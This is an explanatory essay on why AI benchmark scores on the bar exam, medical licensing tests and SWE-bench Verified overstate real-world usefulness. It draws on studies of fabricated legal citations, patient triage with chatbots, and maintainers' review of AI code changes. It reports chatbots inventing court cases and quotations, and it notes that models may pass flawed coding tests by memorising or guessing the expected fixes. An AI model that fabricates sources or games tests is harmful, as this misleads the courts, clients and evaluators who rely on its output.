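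In Big Technology's June 2026 interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton said his forecast was mistaken because hospitals do more scans when reading them becomes cheaper, and because he had known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and did nothing but interpret scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he isn't sure whether there will be fewer radiologists.

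His prediction about what AI would be able to do had not come true after five years. After ten, it is right about many individual findings and nearly right about abdominal CT, but nobody has shown that one system can read everything radiologists read. Much of his error was therefore in the timing.

The advice would have been wrong even if AI had read every scan perfectly by 2021, because hospitals would still have needed people for the other two-thirds of the work. Hinton could have learned this in 2016 by asking a few radiologists. Gans and his co-authors studied the job for their book *Prediction Machines* and concluded that people would keep five roles, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overriding the machine.

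But radiologists' success so far doesn't show that cheap, accurate AI would leave their jobs intact, because hospitals haven't yet had an AI that could do most of the reading. Hinton's first reason also explains little of the past decade's demand. If AI had already made reading scans much cheaper, radiologists would probably not be so scarce or so well paid.

A doctor writing in The New Republic eight years after Hinton's talk knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because they believed such predictions.

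Others now read too much into the forecast's failure. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) uses it to question calls for restrictions on AI, most of which don't depend on what happens to radiologists. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Because they seemed especially exposed to AI and are thriving, he is more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than it would be if radiologists were the workers AI could most easily replace. They are protected because most of their work isn't reading scans and demand for scans keeps growing. A call-center worker who spends the whole day answering routine questions about bills has neither protection.

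## GPT-4's bar exam score and the use of chatbots in legal work

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI estimated that this score was around the 90th percentile of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

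Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the figure. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* says the news that a machine had outscored nine out of ten test-takers put the legal profession "on its heels".

### Nine out of ten of whom?

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its estimate. But Illinois used to publish percentiles for its own, very similar exam, and a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in its February 2019 chart.

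Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. On the most recent July chart, GPT-4's score was at only about the 68th percentile.

July's candidates also include people retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time takers alone. Their average score was 287.6. Martínez assumed that their scores followed a bell curve and worked out the spread from the pass rate:

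standard deviation = (average score − passing score) ÷ z

Here z is the number of standard deviations the passing score lies below the average, and it depends only on the share of people who pass. For example, if the passing score is 266 and 75% pass, z is 0.67 and the standard deviation is about 32 points. GPT-4's score is then a third of a standard deviation above average, which beats 63% of first-time test takers. Martínez estimated 62% using New York's pass rate.

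Finally, Martínez removed everyone who had failed. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez argues that this is the right comparison for anyone who wants to know how GPT-4 measures up to actual lawyers. The results also differ between the two halves of the exam:

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
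| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 scored 140 on the written half of the bar exam, an unremarkable pass. Its 15th-percentile ranking makes that sound worse than it is, because Martínez compared it only with people who had scored at least 135. Still, lawyers spend far more time writing than answering multiple-choice questions, so a client should care most about the written half.

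Much of OpenAI's claim held up. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions again and it got 75.6% right, almost the same as the original result. The essay score is less certain, because the lawyers who graded the answers had no official scoring guide and hadn't trained as bar examiners. But GPT-4's total was 28 points above the passing score in most states, so the graders would have to have been very wrong for it to have really failed. GPT-3.5 also ranks lower against first-time test takers, in the 2nd percentile, so GPT-4 was still a very large improvement. The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's lower percentile, according to VnExpress.

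### What the exam takes for granted

Even a correct percentile would be weak evidence that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's research. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions, write essays from memory, and complete practical tasks using legal materials that the examiners supply, so they never have to find a case. Examiners can leave out research because law schools teach it and hardly anyone who knows enough law to pass would invent a court decision and cite it.

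A person who passes the bar exam is very unlikely to invent sources, but GPT-4 passed and still invented them. Medical licensing exams, like the bar exam, don't test ordinary human skills because candidates are expected to have them already.

Memorization is another reason to discount a model's score. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that GPT-4 had probably seen all earlier bar exam questions and their answers in training, and objects that OpenAI's documents don't mention checking for this. That objection seems too strong, since the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes rerunning each exam without the questions the model had seen and reporting the lower of the two scores. But even on new questions, GPT-4 could draw on what it had memorized in training, which made a closed-book exam more like an open-book one.

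### Mata v. Avianca

On March 1, 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, filed a document citing court decisions that didn't exist. According to a case summary by Midpage, Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT for the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the document. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find several of the cases. When Judge Kevin Castel asked for copies, Mata's lawyers sent excerpts that were also fabricated.

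Schwartz had practiced law for 30 years. At a hearing in June, he said he had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it, and cited it anyway, according to notes published by Inner City Press. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and thought it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". His firm's subscription to a legal database covered few federal cases, so when a case was missing he supposed ChatGPT was finding it somewhere else.

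This reasoning would have made some sense for a search engine, which returns documents that somebody has written. If a case appears in one search engine and not in another, the second probably has gaps. But ChatGPT, as he used it, composed text that resembled a citation. Its answers were convincing because they included details such as party names and page numbers, which normally mean that a person has looked the case up.

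Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. His *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* says that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

### More than 2,000 cases

In April 2025 the French lawyer Damien Charlotin began collecting court decisions about material that AI had made up, usually citations. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

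Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes any decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 US cases in the database in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases had a professional sanction on record. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

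The database doesn't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many people used AI without trouble or how many fake citations went unnoticed. US federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, and Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many fake-citation cases, all things considered.

The worldwide quarterly count has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though late additions will probably raise that. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

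Some of the decline may be because the errors have become harder to spot. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a federal appeals court wrote in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law. An opposing lawyer can discover in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Filings can also contain invented facts, such as the police testimony that ChatGPT made up, described in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

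### Legal research tools and newer models

Companies that run legal databases now sell AI tools that search the database first and then write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some companies claimed that this eliminated fabrication. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest companies in legal research. The tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

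Searching makes a tool more likely to cite real cases, but it can still misdescribe them. Error rates are hard to compare because they can include different kinds of mistakes. Social Science Space (2026) cites another study that found an error rate of 58%, counting errors ranging from non-existent cases to wrong authors. A tool that never invents cases could still do badly on such a test.

To measure fabricated citations alone, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases and counted one as fabricated if the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. The chance of at least one fabrication in a document with 20 citations follows from their rates, if errors are independent:

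| Model | Fabricated citations | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 74% |

Errors probably cluster in particular documents, which would make the last column too high. But even the best of these models wasn't safe to use without checking its output, and the newest was worse than the one from mid-2024. Newer models also put more citations in each document and draw on less famous cases, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so these figures may not describe current models. They also don't cover the paid versions available at the time.

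AI has become much better at checking citations. Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 passages, most of them from real briefs, and planted errors in many of them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught 84% of the errors. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, reports that GPT-5 caught every citation to a non-existent case. The model also found mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs written before chatbots existed.

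It did worse with page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 55%. This implies that nearly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer could still save time by using it to find fake cases, but would have to look up whatever it flagged.

### What the lawyers told the courts

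GPT-4's bar exam score can't explain the most famous case of a lawyer relying on a chatbot's fake citations, though hearing that a chatbot beat nine out of ten future lawyers could make a busy lawyer less likely to check its work. OpenAI announced the score on March 14, 2023, 13 days after Schwartz's fake cases reached the court. The published result at the time came from *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), which found that GPT-3.5 was not yet passing the multiple-choice section and trailed human test-takers by about 17 percentage points. Schwartz said he had heard about ChatGPT from his college-aged children and from articles, according to a news report posted by Washington Courts.

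404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* covers later cases, and none of the explanations it printed mentions the bar exam either. Reporters went through court records for the lawyers' explanations and apologies. Lawyers blamed a three-day deadline, an internet outage, vertigo, the death of a spouse and, most often, their assistants. Several said they hadn't known that AI could make up cases.

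Lawyers facing a penalty have a reason to choose the most forgivable explanation. Schwartz said that ChatGPT had only supplemented other research, which Castel called untruthful, according to Legal Dive. But "I read that it scored in the top 10% on the bar exam" would have been a fairly respectable excuse, so the fact that nobody quoted there used it is some evidence against the exam's influence. The news could still have given lawyers a vaguer sense that AI was good at law, which they might not remember or think to mention.

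Trust in a familiar supplier seems to have misled some lawyers more directly. A Louisiana lawyer told the court she had checked her citations with a Westlaw product without realizing that it used AI. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared legal technology companies' past and present marketing and thinks most of them made exaggerated claims about fabrication and later backtracked.

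Personal experience can also mislead people. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used a LexisNexis AI tool since the previous summer without noticing a problem and would have highly recommended it. If a tool gets 17% of its answers wrong, about one user in six will still get ten correct answers in a row, and users who don't check the answers will think their runs are longer.

Haste is a different kind of explanation, because a lawyer in a hurry may know that AI makes mistakes and take the risk. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. This share partly reflects how common small practices are in the US, but their lawyers also have less help and less access to expensive databases. Pfefferkorn also found that in many cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI could be wrong.

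Warning lawyers about fabricated cases should help those who don't know about them, but may do little for those in a hurry. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a written policy on AI, and more than 200 people there had taken its training. When the lawyer learned that his filing quoted passages that didn't exist, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't fix his mistaken description of the cases.

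The exam score may have mattered more to people without a lawyer. They are the largest group in the US data, and Liu and colleagues note that they often don't know AI can invent cases and can't afford the databases they would need to check. A chatbot that has passed the bar exam sounds like a substitute to someone who needs a lawyer and can't pay for one. But the 404 Media and Pfefferkorn studies left these people out, so there is little evidence of what they had heard.

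After a clerk used AI to write a filing that cited fake cases, one Texas lawyer forbade his staff to use AI for anything. He also required anyone who helps draft a document to give him a printout of every case it cites, with the relevant passage marked. The printout rule would have caught the fake cases without the ban.

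## Medical exam scores and patients who ask chatbots for advice

Language models began passing medical licensing exams a few months before GPT-4 passed the bar exam. The usual measure is MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from such exams. People need about 60% to pass. When MedQA came out in 2020, the best program tested on it got 37% of the American questions right. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2% in December 2022, and its successor scored 86.5% the following May. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 96%.

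It is natural to expect chatbots with near-perfect medical exam scores to give patients good advice too. Researchers have now tested this expectation in several large trials.

### What the examiner has already done

A question on a medical licensing exam might look like this invented example. A 45-year-old woman has had several attacks of pain under her right ribs in the past two months, usually an hour after a fatty meal. She has no fever and her skin is not yellow. Is the most likely cause gallstones, a stomach ulcer, kidney stones or a heart attack?

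The examiner has picked out the facts that matter, including two symptoms the woman doesn't have. At home, she might type only "I keep getting stomach ache, could it be stress?" A doctor would ask about fatty food and yellow skin, but she may not have noticed the link with the first and has no reason to mention that she doesn't have the second.

The list of answers also helps the model. If it can rule out three of the four answers, it will get the question right even if it would never have thought of gallstones, and if it guesses at random, it will be right a quarter of the time. Patients don't supply such a list, and the one possibility they suggest may be wrong.

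*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training makes this problem worse. A language model learns to continue the text it receives, which doesn't teach it to identify missing information. So a model that can name the question a doctor would ask may still not ask it.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about an illness. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios to imagine themselves in. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

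Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

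The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, without a participant in between:

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one when talking to a participant | Model alone picks the right level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did far worse than the models alone. No more than 34.5% of final answers in any of the three groups named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. All four groups did about equally badly at choosing the level of care, with 43% of answers right overall, compared with 20% for guessing.

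A separate problem is that even when the models were given the whole case, they chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time on average (last column of the table). They nearly always suggested a plausible illness but often misjudged how urgent it was.

Part of the gap on conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They also weren't ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. But the control group was scored and paid the same way and still did better.

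### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone and in 69% in conversation with participants, but participants named one in at most 34.5% of their answers. More of the loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

To see what went wrong in the conversations, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

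One missing detail can greatly change how serious a patient's headache appears. Suppose that one in 500 people who ask a chatbot about a headache has bleeding around the brain, and that the headache came on suddenly for 80% of those with a bleed and 2% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a patient who reports a sudden headache has about a 7% chance of a bleed, which is an emergency. If the patient leaves that detail out, the model can only use the original 0.2% estimate, and rest and painkillers look like reasonable advice.

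The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another told a participant in Britain to call the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

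Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked suggestions at random. They had few ways to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

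### Why the usual tests missed it

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. First they gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models mostly passed, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

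They then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it each scenario, and had it chat with the model being tested. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose the right level of care for it, and did not predict how well people named conditions.

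The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got the level of care right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Real people vary in what they notice, how they describe it and what they believe. Telling GPT-4o to act as if it has no medical knowledge probably doesn't stop it from using medical knowledge about which symptoms matter.

The experiment by Bean and colleagues shows that a model can have the medical knowledge and still not help the person using it. Their website summarizes the study as showing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors", which is too broad a conclusion from three 2024 models that people used in one particular way.

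### Chatbots that interview the patient

If patients leave out important facts, the chatbot could ask about them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that does this. People in a blinded comparison rated it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot, though a chatbot can seem helpful without being accurate.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of five versions of a chatbot, all running on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers recruited 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who had symptoms of their own and randomly assigned each to one version. One version answered health questions as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked questions that medical schools teach, such as when the pain started and what makes it worse. The other two had to keep the conversation going for several turns but could choose their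 own questions.

Two weeks later, participants reported any diagnosis they had received from a doctor or other clinician. The researchers counted a chatbot as right if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The versions that asked standard questions were right 78% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. All the versions used the same model, so the way the chatbot ran the conversation must have caused the improvement.

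The chatbots' suggestions were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. That comparison favors the chatbots, because the clinicians couldn't ask any questions themselves. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), a shorter account of the study, acknowledges this limitation. The reported diagnoses could also be wrong.

A more important reason not to compare the 78% with the Oxford study's 34.5% is that Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's suggestions, while the 34.5% measures people's conclusions. The closer comparison is with the 66–73% of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. Interviewing patients should reduce the amount of relevant information they leave out, but Breda and colleagues didn't test whether people could pick the right suggestion out of five.

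In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot built on newer Gemini 2.5 models, at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed 100 patients about their problem before their urgent care appointments. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it if it became unsafe, but never had to. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice was right for 56%.

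Other doctors, who didn't know which plans came from AMIE, rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. The trial had no control group and excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. The clinicians could read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, which may have influenced some of their diagnoses.

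### Chatbots that work with clinicians

A doctor can choose among a chatbot's suggestions so that the patient doesn't have to. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this arrangement with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes, and it wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see.

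The average consultation fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. Patients rated ease of communication with the doctor at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 without the chatbot. Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.7, compared with 1.7 for the control group's reports. But the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so a note from a nurse might have achieved much of the same gain. Patients did just as well when they used the chatbot alone as when staff helped them.

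The best evidence on patients' health comes from Kenya, where Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in 2025 for *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The clinics' staff were mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no doctor to consult. The researchers randomly gave half of the 103 officers a tool that checked their notes as they typed and flagged possible mistakes. The tool used GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study, and cost about four cents per patient.

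Officers with the tool kept better records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as those of officers without it, and the result for treatment plans was similar. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients of officers without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a margin of error from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The tool may therefore have helped patients a little, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm it.

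Some benefits would not show up in that measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and, thanks to the tool, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A missed heart problem might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks.

Clinicians can also fail to use good advice, like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the Kenyan tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20% of the warnings and ignored 23%.

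Medical training probably helps people use a model's answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But these were written cases, so someone had already chosen which facts to include.

### Better models or better interfaces?

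The gap between what models know and what patients get from them has narrowed, probably more because of better interfaces than better models. Several of the successful systems used models no stronger than those in the Oxford study. Breda and colleagues made the only clean comparison, keeping the model fixed and changing only how it ran the conversation.

Improvements in models have helped less with deciding how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when researchers entered the same text several times, GPT-5 gave right advice on some attempts and wrong advice on others in 42% of cases.

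Newer models still benefit when someone selects the facts for them. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, both models generally did better with organized clinical information about patients' back pain, and both often missed signs of serious disease.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer health questions, has also had trouble with emergencies. A study published in *Nature Medicine* the next month found that it recommended too little care in more than half of simulated emergencies, according to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. It was also more likely to suggest less urgent care when the patient,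 or a friend or relative, played down the symptoms.

According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up questions. This is a reasonable objection, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar one. But the Oxford participants could talk with the chatbot as long as they liked, and they still did poorly. A lack of follow-up questions also can't explain the error in the asthma case, where the chatbot already had the crucial information.

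The Oxford experiment could be repeated with current models, with one group using an ordinary chatbot and another using one that interviews them. This would show how much newer models and interviewing each improve the results. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomized trial across the United States with Included Health, a health care company.

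### Who asks chatbots, and why they trust the answers

One in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month in 2024, according to a poll by the health research organization KFF that Bean and colleagues cite. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that up to a fifth of questions to chatbots concern medicine. In early 2025, most Americans in the online survey reported in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* still went to search engines first with health questions and found them more useful than chatbots, even though people who take online surveys are probably keener than average on new technology.

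Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, reports that a recurring theme at patient safety workshops in October was that British patients now ask chatbots what they used to ask Google.

People can rely on a chatbot without having a high opinion of it. *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (GMJ News, 2026) describes a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that attributes this reliance mainly to poor access to care. Someone who can't see a doctor for three weeks might think a chatbot is right only 60% of the time and still ask it.

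There is less evidence on why people trust the answers. A confident tone persuaded at least one Oxford participant. Using a chatbot may also build trust, since the Boston patients viewed AI more favorably after talking to AMIE. Exam scores could matter too, but none of these studies tested that.

Flashman asks whether the NHS should teach people to use chatbots safely, since they will use them anyway. A trial in China suggests that even very short lessons can help. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 2,113 people consult the same chatbot. Half of them first took lessons that included videos of 30 seconds or less on topics such as how to start a conversation. Based on the conversations, evaluators rated people's awareness of their own health needs at an average of 2.95 for those who took the lessons and 2.34 for the others. People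 aged 40 and over gained twice as much from the lessons as younger people.

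## Coding benchmarks and the productivity of software developers

Medical exams leave out much of what doctors do, but many coding benchmarks use problems from real software projects. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies used to quote their scores on it with nearly every new model. Researchers have tested two inferences that someone might draw from reading that a model solves 80% of the benchmark's problems: that the model could do 80% of a programmer's bug fixes, and that programmers who use it must be working much faster.

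### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem began as an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that a developer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the developer's change, and has to write its own change.

One issue concerned a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), meaning that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests grade each change. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so a model gets no credit for a fix that breaks something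 else. The model never sees the tests, and nobody reads its code. Its change counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

### From a third to 95%

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, when its GPT-4o model solved about a third of the problems. The best score was 74.9% a year later and 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

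It gave two reasons. First, many of the tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function to have a particular name that wasn't in the issue. Others checked for changes that weren't part of the issue. The original fix for the missing zero, for example, also dealt with two other bugs, and the tests covered all three.

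Second, some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the projects' code is public. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short piece of one issue, the model reproduced the developer's fix exactly.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed even if the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%, and its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now has the label "Flawed". According to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A model with that score fails only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that the engineers thought were nearly impossible because of their tests or descriptions. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, and the score can't show which.

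OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

### Would the project accept the change?

A project may also reject changes that pass the tests. In open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decide whether to merge it into the code. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests what AI systems can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) what maintainers thought of AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

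Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change.

Reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been accepted before. Since reviewers differ in taste, it would be unfair to expect a model to reach 100%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The average adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the models' average test score.

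METR's averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged the models' changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers were therefore a little over half as likely to accept an AI change that passed the tests as they were to accept a human one.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other changes broke something else or didn't fix the bug, and the tests had missed these failures. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, since each had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. The acceptance rate also rose from older models to newer ones, though perhaps more slowly than the test scores. So the models weren't only getting better at passing the tests, but this doesn't rule out memorization,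 since a maintainer would also accept a memorized fix.

### Building the maintainer into the benchmark

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark meant to score code changes on what maintainers care about. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed the criteria a change should meet. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

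In one task, the model has to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The maintainer had ruled that code with this flaw should not be merged. The output is identical, so the code would pass a test that checks only the output. But if somebody later changed the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there.

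Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current, harder version of the benchmark, which has larger tasks with more unstated requirements. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%.

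Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score so far, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published later in November, doesn't list that model but reports 47.3% for Opus 5.5, 46.2% for Gemini 4 Neon and 43.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The 49.1% score is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Changes that clear every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share that clear them must be higher than 49.1%. If those changes earned 80% of the points on average, about 61% of all changes cleared the blockers.

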